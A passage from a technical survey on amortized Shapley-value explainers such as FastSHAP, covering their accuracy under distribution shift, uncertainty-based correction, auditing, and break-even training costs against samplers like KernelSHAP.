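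The test also favored FEX, much as the earlier tests favored surrogate-based explainers, because FEX's reward comes from the explained model's output on masked images, which is nearly what the test measures. FastSHAP trains on coalition values and uses no SHAP explanations, contrary to Pan and colleagues' argument that it is limited by the quality of the SHAP explanations it imitates. Its lower score may partly reflect a different goal, since Shapley values average over all coalitions, not just the small ones that keep the prediction high.

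The comparison leaves out ViT Shapley, which beat LRP in its own tests and starts from a network already adapted to masked images. FEX has the stronger removal scores on ImageNet, but it has not replaced Shapley explainers for users who need attributions that add up to the prediction. In late 2026, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues still built their vision-language explainer on FastSHAP because they wanted to divide the attribution for each answer between the image and the question.

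## Errors on individual inputs and under distribution shift

Most published accuracy figures for explainers are averages over a test set, but people use explanations one at a time. An applicant who asks why a bank's model rejected their loan application needs that explanation to be accurate.

### Why a low average can hide large errors

Training minimizes the mean error over the training distribution, so a kind of input that makes up 1% of the data has 1% of the weight. Suppose an explainer's squared error is 0.30 on such a group and 0.010 on all other inputs. Eliminating the group's error would lower the loss by 0.003, less than the 0.004 from reducing the error on the other inputs from 0.010 to 0.006. A network with limited capacity or training time can therefore reach a lower loss by leaving the error on the rare group high.

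In Stiller and colleagues' test with yes-or-no outputs for flow around a cylinder, OperatorSHAP had a median relative error of 0.40. A quarter of the explanations had an error below 0.21, and another quarter had an error above 0.64. The test used only ten inputs, explained at three points each, so it provides little information about the worst cases.

An explainer can also fail on a whole type of data. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained FastSHAP-style explainers for classifiers of heartbeats and of synthetic signals. They scored each explanation by the rank correlation between the regions' attributions and the change in output when a plausible alternative replaced each region. The explainer for heartbeats scored 0.56, but those for two synthetic datasets scored −0.18 and 0.00. The team's slow sampler scored 0.62 and 0.78 on those two datasets. A redesigned explainer,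 trained directly on the sampler's values, scored 0.56 and 0.69 on them, which contradicts the team's conclusion that the classifiers' responses to the synthetic signals were too close to noise for a network to learn.

Users can't detect such errors from a single forward pass. Normalization makes even a bad explanation add up to the right total, and a second run gives the same numbers. With a sampler, users can estimate the error by comparing results from separate random orders. In the income example, the estimate from a single order is 0.15 above or below education's exact value. The standard error is 0.03 for the average of 25 orders and 0.015 for the average of 100.

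Menadjiev and colleagues found that their sampler's standard error was proportional to the number of orders raised to the power −0.495, almost exactly the theoretical −0.5. At 128 orders, the noise was about 14% of the average size of an attribution, so reducing it to 7% would take 512 orders.

### Four causes and what to retrain

**Rare inputs** come from the training distribution, but training includes too few of them. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* proves that an ideal explainer is exact for every input with a positive probability of occurring in training. The proof covers an input that occurs once in a million draws, but a real training run may never contain it. Developers can add more rare inputs to the training data or explain them with a sampler.

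The guarantee does not cover **inputs from a new distribution**. With conditional removal, a change in distribution can also change the correct attributions. In the coin example, two columns always record the same flip, the model uses only the first, and each column gets 0.25. If a change in data collection makes the columns independent, the correct attributions for the same input and model become 0.5 and 0, because the second column no longer carries information about the first. Developers therefore have to retrain the surrogate as well as the explainer. With a fixed baseline, the correct attributions depend only on the model and the input, so only the explainer needs retraining.

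**Updating a model** makes its explainer out of date, because most explainers don't run the model when they explain an input. A common sanity check is to replace the model's weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. Menadjiev and colleagues note that this check requires retraining their explainer. Without retraining, an explainer that takes only the original input would give the same raw output as before.

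An update that barely changes $v$ on any coalition also barely changes the Shapley values, by the same $2\varepsilon$ bound as before. But a model can change a lot on partial inputs while its predictions stay the same. If an update replaces $f(x)=x_1$ in the coin example with $g(x)=x_2$, every prediction on real data is unchanged, but with a baseline of zero, the attributions for the input $(1,1)$ switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The old explanation still has the right total, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

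If the surrogate fails on new inputs, the explainer learns the wrong game, even if the explained model still works well on those inputs. Running a sampler on the same surrogate cannot reveal this or any other surrogate error.

| Cause | Can a sampler run on the old surrogate reveal it? | What to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Rare inputs | yes, if the surrogate is accurate on them | explainer, with more such inputs |
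| New distribution | only the explainer's own error | explainer, and the surrogate if removal is conditional |
| Updated model | no | surrogate, then explainer |
| Failing surrogate | no | surrogate on the new inputs, then explainer |

Developers who train on stored Shapley estimates must also recompute them whenever the model or the surrogate changes. The old explainer's weights can still be a useful starting point for retraining.

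### Measured failures under shift

Yang and colleagues trained a text classifier and its explainer on Yelp reviews, then used the explainer on the classifier's predictions for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The explainer's rank correlation with permutation sampling estimates was about 0.50 on SST-2, compared with 0.61 on Yelp. KernelSHAP with 100 coalitions reached 0.46 on SST-2 and took 1.6 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 seconds for the explainer.

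The drop from 0.61 to 0.50 probably understates the harm, because Shapley values were much easier to estimate by sampling on the new texts. On Yelp, KernelSHAP reached only 0.24 with 200 coalitions, and the explainer beat it even when it used 2,000. On SST-2, the explainer was only 0.04 ahead of KernelSHAP with 100 coalitions. Yang and colleagues advise against explaining predictions in a new domain without verification.

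Another experiment used explanations to adapt a sentence-pair classifier to a paraphrase dataset. Accuracy was 68.0% with the explainer's attributions, 67.4% with KernelSHAP and 67.3% with constant attributions. These differences are too small to show that the attributions were accurate in the new domain.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* tests an explainer on a model that keeps changing. It trains a game-playing agent, a surrogate and an explainer at the same time, and varies how many updates the surrogate and explainer receive for each update of the agent. With one or two updates, the explainer's error rose sharply while the agent's play was improving fastest. With 10 or 50, the error stayed fairly low. The agent played the same tiny code-breaking game as before, so these ratios may not apply to larger models.

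The same study measured how training on data from the wrong distribution affects a surrogate's accuracy. A surrogate trained on situations from the agent's earlier play was less accurate than one trained on situations from its current play. Giving more weight to stored moves that the current agent was more likely to make reduced the error but did not remove it, and weighting cannot add situations that are missing from the stored data.

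For gradual shifts, the closest evidence comes from a different kind of explainer, one that breaks a network's hidden activations into learned components. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an experiment that rotated and rescaled the input distribution of a small two-layer network step by step. The faithfulness gap grew steadily for a fixed explainer but stayed near zero for one that adapted to the new data. A Shapley explainer may degrade similarly, but this experiment cannot show how fast.

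No one appears to have published measurements of a Shapley explainer's attribution error on corrupted images, on scans from a hospital outside the training data, or on adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause a mistake. Good results on held-out data from the same source as the training data, such as those of Covert and colleagues on ImageNette, do not show how large the error would be on these inputs.

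Because an explainer is itself a neural network, an attacker could probably find a small change to the input that alters the explanation without changing the prediction. Normalization would not prevent this. Menadjiev and colleagues measured how much explanations change under small changes to the input, but did not test deliberate attacks. On heartbeats, their FastSHAP-style explainer was about twice as stable as the sampler (0.37 compared with 0.76, where lower is better). On one synthetic dataset, it was less stable (1.00 compared with 0.68).

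### Predicting which explanations are wrong

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) uses the explainer for inputs on which it is likely to be accurate and adds samples for the others. It tells the two groups apart with either of two uncertainty scores, computed for each input.

The first, deep uncertainty, measures disagreement among 20 explainers trained with different random seeds. It is the variance of their attributions for each feature, averaged over the features. Schwab and Karlen had used a similar idea in CXPlain. Its weakness is that retrained explainers can share the same errors, as those of Yang and colleagues did on sentence pairs.

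The second, learned uncertainty, comes from a small network that predicts the squared difference between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate. The expected squared difference includes the sampler's variance, so a score can be high because the explainer is wrong or only because the sampler is noisy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues train this network on the same inputs as the explainer. If the explainer has partly memorized its labels, its errors on those inputs will be unusually small, so the score may underestimate the error on new inputs.

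The user then chooses the coverage, which is the share of inputs that will get the explainer's output unchanged. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the 80th percentile of the scores on a separate calibration set.

The researchers tested the method on two tabular datasets and two text classifiers, one for Yelp reviews and one for toxic language (the Toxigen dataset). They used 4,000 inputs per dataset, half for training, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing. The reference values were KernelSHAP estimates, run to convergence for the tabular data and with about 8,000 model calls per text. The next table shows mean squared errors at a coverage of 50%. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

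| Dataset | All inputs | Half with the lowest scores | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News articles | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On the census and Toxigen data, the average error was about eight times as large in the half of the inputs with high scores as in the other half. On the news articles, it was only about 1.6 times as large, so the scores were much less useful there. For both text classifiers, learned uncertainty sorted the inputs almost as well as their actual errors would have.

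Both scores target squared error, and an explanation can have a large squared error but still rank the features well. A user who cares mainly about the ranking could train the learned score to predict rank correlation instead.

### Correcting a prediction with extra samples

For inputs above the threshold, Monteiro Paes and colleagues mix the explainer's output $a$ with a sampled estimate $m$:

$$\lambda a+(1-\lambda)m.$$

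Let $A$ be the explainer's squared error and $V$ the sampler's variance. If the sampler is unbiased and its errors are independent of the explainer's, the expected squared error of the mix is $\lambda^2A+(1-\lambda)^2V$. The best weight and the resulting error are

$$\lambda=\frac{V}{A+V},\qquad \frac{AV}{A+V}.$$

The best mix is more accurate on average than either estimate alone, unless one of them is already exact.

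In the income example, the explainer's output $(0.35,\,0.25,\,0.10)$ has a squared error of $A=0.020$, and the estimate from a single random order has a variance of $V=0.045$. The best weight on the explainer is $0.045/0.065=0.69$, which gives an expected error of 0.014. Replacing the explainer's output with the sampled estimate would raise the error to 0.045. Likewise, in the experiments on the news and Toxigen data, where the sampler was less accurate than the explainer, replacing the explainer's output made the explanations worse, while mixing the two improved them.

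Nobody knows $A$ and $V$ for a single input. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore group the calibration inputs by uncertainty score and fit one weight per group, using a second sampled estimate $m'$ in place of the exact values:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum\langle m-m',\,m-a\rangle}{\sum\|a-m\|^2}.$$

If the two estimates are independent and unbiased, the noise in $m'$ averages out of the numerator, which leaves $V$ per input. The denominator averages $A+V$ per input, so the formula recovers the best weight for the group. The second estimate can be noisy if the group is large, but it must come from a separate run, because using the same run twice would make the numerator zero and give the explainer no weight.

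Mixing improved the worst explanations on all four datasets, even when only 20% of the inputs received it. On Yelp, the worst 4% of explanations with mixing had a higher rank correlation with the reference than the worst 10% without it. The average correlation over all Yelp texts rose from about 0.2 to more than 0.3. On Toxigen, the method was more accurate with 1,000 model calls than permutation sampling was with about 6,000.

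These explainers started out weak, which left more room for improvement. The Yelp explainer was trained on 2,000 texts with labels from 12 random orders each, whereas Yang and colleagues used 20,000 texts and 25 orders. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test image classifiers.

Yang and colleagues use a simpler correction that treats the explainer's output as the result from one more random order. The table shows rank correlations with the reference. The explainer alone, without any random orders, scored 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI's sentence pairs.

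| Random orders | Yelp, orders alone | Yelp, with explainer | MNLI, orders alone | MNLI, with explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

On Yelp, combining the explainer's output with three feature orders was as accurate as using five orders alone. Giving the explainer more weight might improve accuracy further. By itself, it was about as accurate as three orders, so in a mix with two orders its weight should be roughly 0.6 instead of one third. The published algorithm also divides the sum by the number of orders $m$ instead of $m+1$. With two orders, this makes every attribution 50% too large but doesn't change the ranking.

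### Does the calibration survive a shift?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite a theoretical guarantee for the error among inputs below the threshold. The guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Their training, calibration and test inputs all came from the same dataset, so the experiments do not show how the method behaves under distribution shift.

If a distribution shift pushes more inputs above the threshold, the change is easy to notice because the average number of model calls rises. Sampling 12 orders for a census record with 12 features takes 145 calls. At 80% coverage, 20% of inputs are above the threshold, and the average is 30 calls per explanation, counting the explainer's own run as one. If a shift raises that share to 60%, the average rises to 88 calls, though the explanations may still be good.

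Scores that stay low while the errors grow are more dangerous. The learned score is especially prone to this because its network was trained on the same inputs as the explainer and can be wrong about the same unfamiliar ones. Disagreement between explainers may be a better signal, since training does not force them to agree on inputs unlike the training data. Neither score can detect an update to the model being explained, because both would stay the same for every input.

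The mixing weights can also become outdated. Suppose the explainer's squared error in the income example rises from 0.020 to 0.20 for a new group of applicants, but its weight stays at 0.69. The expected error of the mix is then 0.10, more than twice the sampled estimate's error of 0.045. Updating the weight to the correct value of 0.18 would reduce the mix's expected error to 0.037.

Developers can refit the threshold and the weights on recent inputs without retraining the explainer. Refitting requires two independent sampler runs per input and no true labels. It helps only if the scores still separate good explanations from bad ones, which developers can check with the same runs.

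### Auditing an explainer in use

A practical audit checks the surrogate first, because errors there make every later comparison misleading.

1. Draw a random sample of recent inputs and a separate sample of unusual ones. Keep the two sets of results apart, since only the random sample can estimate the overall error rate.
2. Run the surrogate and the current model on the complete inputs and compare their outputs.
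3. Fine-tune a copy of the surrogate on other recent inputs, using the current model's outputs as targets. If the copy has a clearly lower loss on masked versions of the sampled inputs, the old surrogate is out of date.
4. Run an unbiased sampler twice on each sampled input with different random seeds, using the updated surrogate if step 3 showed a problem. Compare the explainer with both estimates.

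Step 4 does not need long sampling runs. If $\tilde\phi_1$ and $\tilde\phi_2$ are the two estimates, then

$$\mathbb E\,\langle\phi-\tilde\phi_1,\;\phi-\tilde\phi_2\rangle=\|\phi-\phi^*\|^2,$$

because the two independent errors cancel on average. In the income example with single-order estimates, this product is 0.035, 0.095 or −0.025, depending on which orders the two runs draw. Its average is 0.020, the explainer's exact squared error. Such rough estimates work for the mean over many inputs, but deciding whether one particular explanation is wrong takes a longer run.

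Auditors can choose unusual inputs using the uncertainty scores, new data sources or the explained model's own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports the last option. It studied ordinary SHAP explanations and the model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant training data. Explanations of low-uncertainty inputs were more stable, and removing their top-ranked features changed the predictions more. The second result is weaker evidence, since a confident prediction may drop more simply because it starts higher.

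Monitoring the attributions can also show when an extra audit is needed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that, in one experiment, changes in the distribution of attributions revealed input shifts better than the best competing methods. Monitoring attributions cannot reveal concept shift, where the inputs look the same but the correct answers change. Concept shift makes the model's predictions wrong, but it doesn't make the explanations of those predictions wrong. With an amortized explainer, auditors should also monitor the raw inputs, because it may produce typical-looking attributions for unfamiliar inputs.

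For a single important decision, auditors can use new random coalitions to compare the explainer's output with a sampled estimate. If both have the correct total, the one with the lower expected coalition loss is closer to the exact Shapley values. The loss is useful only for comparing estimates, because even accurate attributions can fit poorly. On the shallow-water equation with 64 points, OperatorSHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.996 with the reference values but explained only 57% of the variation in $v$ over random coalitions, and the rest was mostly due to interactions.

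The audit should report the number of large errors as well as the average error. Auditors can define a large error in advance, such as a squared error above 0.05 or a different top-ranked feature, and use longer sampler runs for this count. If none of 300 explanations chosen at random from a period has a large error, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all explanations from that period do. If the explainer fails on a particular group of inputs, developers can use a sampler for that group until they have retrained the explainer. Auditors should repeat the audit after every update of the explained model, before anyone receives new explanations.

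## Training cost and the break-even number of explanations

An explainer saves computation on every explanation, but its developers have to pay for it in advance. The one-time costs are:

- training the surrogate, unless the explained model can handle missing features itself
- computing stored labels or, with FastSHAP, the coalition values for each training step
- training the explainer, including extra runs to choose a learning rate
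- computing labels or coalition values for validation
- computing reference values to measure the finished explainer's error

Most of these costs return whenever the explained model changes. Let $T$ be the one-time cost of a method and $c$ its cost per explanation. The explainer breaks even with an alternative after

$$n^*=\frac{T_{\text{explainer}}-T_{\text{alternative}}}{c_{\text{alternative}}-c_{\text{explainer}}}$$

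explanations. Costs that both methods share, such as the same surrogate, cancel out. If the alternative is as fast as the explainer and needs no training, the explainer never breaks even.

### FastSHAP's timings on two image datasets

Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP on one V100 GPU in 2021. On ImageNette, training took 146.49 minutes, and explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP needed 73.22 minutes to train its surrogate and 586.12 minutes per 1,000 images. The break-even number is

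$$\frac{146.49-73.22}{0.58612-0.00004}\approx125\text{ images}.$$

This assumes that the 146 minutes include training FastSHAP's surrogate, which they probably do. The paper gives training times for the "surrogate and/or explainer models", and the "and" can refer only to FastSHAP because KernelSHAP trains only a surrogate and CXPlain only an explainer. If the assumption is wrong, the break-even number doubles to 250.

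On CIFAR-10, which has about five times as many training images, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train. KernelSHAP's surrogate model took 362 minutes to train, and KernelSHAP then needed 460 minutes to explain every 1,000 images. FastSHAP therefore breaks even, taking less total time than KernelSHAP, after about 720 images. If the 694 minutes don't include training the surrogate, it breaks even after about 1,500.

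The break-even number is far larger against gradient methods. GradCAM needs no training and took 0.30 minutes per 1,000 ImageNette images, so FastSHAP breaks even after about 563,000 images. A service that explains one image per second would take six and a half days to explain that many. GradCAM does not estimate Shapley values, so this comparison matters only to users who would accept either kind of explanation.

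Napolitano and Cagliero repeated the timings on a newer A6000 GPU. The table shows the break-even numbers calculated from both sets of timings, assuming FastSHAP's training time includes training the surrogate. DeepSHAP quickly approximates Shapley values for neural networks.

| Alternative to FastSHAP | ImageNette, 2021 | ImageNette, 2026 | CIFAR-10, 2021 | CIFAR-10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
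| KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 125 | 558 | 721 | 3,884 |
| DeepSHAP | 24,500 | 20,000 | 130,000 | 138,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 166,000 | 63,800 | 797,000 | 334,000 |
| GradCAM | 563,000 | 120,000 | 2,040,000 | 893,000 |

KernelSHAP took 7.9 seconds per ImageNette image in the newer timings, down from 35, so FastSHAP must explain more images to make up for its training time. GradCAM slowed from 18 to 60 seconds per 1,000 images. A faster GPU cannot explain both changes, so software and batching must matter a great deal. The break-even numbers are therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. LightningSHAP's shorter training would lower the 2026 break-even number against KernelSHAP on ImageNette from 558 images to 88.

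### Break-even at equal accuracy

The formula doesn't account for differences in quality between the two methods' explanations, so its break-even number can be too high or too low. On images, KernelSHAP at its default settings is usually less accurate than a trained explainer. If KernelSHAP needed ten times as many samples to match the explainer's accuracy, FastSHAP would break even on ImageNette after about 13 images, based on the 2021 timings.

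On small tables the bias is in the opposite direction, making the break-even number too low. In the newer timings for the census data, FastSHAP trained in 1,723 seconds and took 0.018 seconds per explanation, while permutation sampling took 15.4 seconds per explanation. (The paper gives the last two figures as times for 1,000 inputs, but its plots of total time seem to fit only if they are seconds per input.) FastSHAP would therefore break even after 112 explanations. But its error was 0.087, compared with 0.004 for the sampler. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the sampler could match FastSHAP's error with about 1/470 of the samples. The break-even number would then be on the order of 100,000.

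### What "600 times faster" leaves out

Jethani and colleagues report that FastSHAP reaches its accuracy on tabular data at least 600 times faster than KernelSHAP and 200 times faster than the best sampler. These ratios compare model calls at the time of use and exclude all training. They count one pass of the explainer as one call and omit the surrogate run that normalization requires. Including that run would halve the ratios.

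Training on the census data uses about 26,000 rows and at least 32 coalitions per row, so each pass makes over 830,000 calls to the surrogate. Training stops only after ten passes without improvement, so it takes at least eleven passes and 9 million calls. The same number of calls would be enough for about 4,600 KernelSHAP explanations at 2,000 calls each, or 18,000 explanations from the best sampler at 500 calls each.

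When training time is included, FastSHAP's speed advantage over KernelSHAP grows with the number of images explained. On ImageNette, FastSHAP was 4.5 times faster for 1,000 images (147 minutes compared with 659) and would be about 40 times faster for 10,000. Excluding training, it was roughly 15,000 times faster.

The speedups reported for Yang and colleagues' text explainer also leave out the time needed to compute its training labels, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* says is spent once for each model. Computing one Yelp label takes about as long as explaining eight reviews with permutation sampling at the explainer's accuracy. The explainer therefore breaks even after about 210,000 reviews if it is trained on all 25,000 labels, or 42,000 if it is trained on 5,000, not counting the training time.

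### Counting in model calls

Running times depend on the machine, so Covert and colleagues counted arithmetic operations for stochastic amortization. One forward pass takes 17.56 billion operations for the ViT-Base classifier and 21.34 billion for the explainer, which has an extra attention block. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass, and updating the weights adds 0.03 billion per image. Training the explainer on one image therefore costs as much as

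$$\frac{3\times21.34+0.03}{17.56}\approx3.65$$

coalition calls. Fifty passes through the data cost about 183 calls per image, and took roughly four hours on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU.

The next table uses the same unit to compare the other amounts of computation, dividing each by the 9,469 images in ImageNette's training set. The surrogate's figure assumes 50 passes, as in ViT Shapley.

| Cost | Calls per training image |
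|---|---|
| Training the surrogate | 150 |
| Labels with 512 samples each | 512 |
| Training the explainer, 50 passes | 183 |
| Validation labels for 1,962 images | 106 |
| Reference values for 100 images, a million samples each | 10,600 |

Computing labels takes the largest share of the calls needed to produce the explainer, and that share grows with the number of samples. FastSHAP has no labels, but coalition calls make up most of its training. With 32 coalitions per image in each of 100 passes, as in ViT Shapley, training takes about 3,565 calls per image, 3,200 of them for coalitions. Trying a second learning rate requires the same number again, compared with 183 calls per image when labels are stored.

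A sampler on the same surrogate also requires training that surrogate, so the comparison excludes this step. The remaining training takes about 7.6 million model calls, not counting those for the reference values, and each new explanation then takes little more than one call. The explainer breaks even after about 3,100 new images compared with KernelSHAP at its default of 2,440 samples, or about 380 compared with the 20,000 samples KernelSHAP needs for the same squared error. Including the reference values would raise these numbers to 44,000 and 5,400, which is a good reason to check explainers with many rough estimates instead of a few near-exact ones.

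Amortization can be worthwhile even before it explains any new images. When Covert and colleagues allowed amortization and KernelSHAP the same 2,440 model calls per training image, amortization had lower error on training sets of 250 or more images.

Their formula doesn't include validation. With 250 images, the budget is 610,000 calls. Labeling all 1,962 validation images with 2,257 samples each would take another 4.4 million. A much smaller validation set might have been enough, but the advantage at 250 images is less certain than it looks. At the largest size, full validation would add less than a fifth to the budget.

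### Why labels can set a minimum

If one label takes as much compute as the explanation a user would otherwise generate, an explainer trained on $N$ labels must produce at least $N$ new explanations to break even. Using fewer samples per label lowers this minimum.

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* puts the explanation ability into the classifier itself, but the break-even number is calculated the same way. The researchers estimate that computing KernelSHAP labels for 1.28 million ImageNet images, at 500 samples each, takes 91.4 GPU-hours, and that training takes another 9.0. A prediction with its explanation then takes 0.39 milliseconds, compared with 257 for KernelSHAP, so the break-even number is 1.41 million explanations, slightly more than the number of labels.

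The weight change can be reused for other classifiers. If ten classifiers share it, each needs about 141,000 explanations to break even, which takes 1.6 days at one explanation per second. The paper's faithfulness tests used 500 images for each of ten datasets, too few to break even.

The break-even number again depends on the accuracy measure. With about 300 samples, KernelSHAP matched the method at finding the most important patch, which would raise the break-even number to 2.35 million. With 1,000 samples, KernelSHAP was still behind on rank correlation, so the number would be below about 700,000.

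Training an explainer can take hours even without labels. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a one-pass image explainer directly on insertion and deletion scores instead of Shapley values. Training took about 4.5 hours, and they report break-even numbers of 1,190 to 19,190 images against three slower methods. Halving the number of removal steps in training reduced the range to 530 to 8,530 images, with a small loss of quality.

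Those figures are based on elapsed time, although training used four GPUs. If the slower methods ran on one GPU, the break-even numbers are four times as large when measured in GPU-hours. In one of the paper's tests, Grad-CAM took 0.014 seconds per image and the explainer took 0.016, so the explainer never breaks even against Grad-CAM, and its better scores are the only reason to use it instead.

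### When amortization does not pay

A researcher who wants to examine fifty unusual predictions should normally use a sampler, because the break-even numbers above are mostly in the hundreds or higher, even against slow samplers. Exact values are also an option on tables with few features. On the census data, FastSHAP needs at least 9 million surrogate runs, enough to compute exact values for about 2,200 people.

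Frequent model updates make it harder to break even, because each version of the model needs to reach the break-even number of explanations separately. Suppose a company retrains a CIFAR-10 classifier and explains 1,000 images every day. Based on the 2026 timings, KernelSHAP with a new surrogate would take 7.3 hours per day, and FastSHAP would take 12 hours.

Starting from the old explainer may reduce this cost. Schinagl and colleagues applied an explainer trained for one vision transformer to a second one. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained on the second model. Three gradient steps on each image raised it to 0.739 but increased the time per image from 0.016 seconds to about half a second. These scores measure only rankings, so accurate Shapley values might still require full retraining.

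Models with fast exact algorithms, such as decision trees, may not need an explainer at all. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes one such algorithm for games built from products of per-feature terms, with a version for trees that runs on CPUs and GPUs. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) covers a class of statistical models in which the prediction is a sum of functions of feature subsets. The algorithm's computing time grows with the square of the number of features, and the researchers tested it with up to 100 features. However, someone who wants conditional Shapley values for a tree model may still need a surrogate network, and the fast tree algorithms do not apply to that network.

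Training an explainer can also be worthwhile below the break-even number if users cannot wait. In the 2021 timings, KernelSHAP took 35 seconds to explain one ImageNette image. A doctor who needs an explanation while looking at a scan may prefer an explainer that produces one immediately, even if the hospital never explains enough scans to break even.
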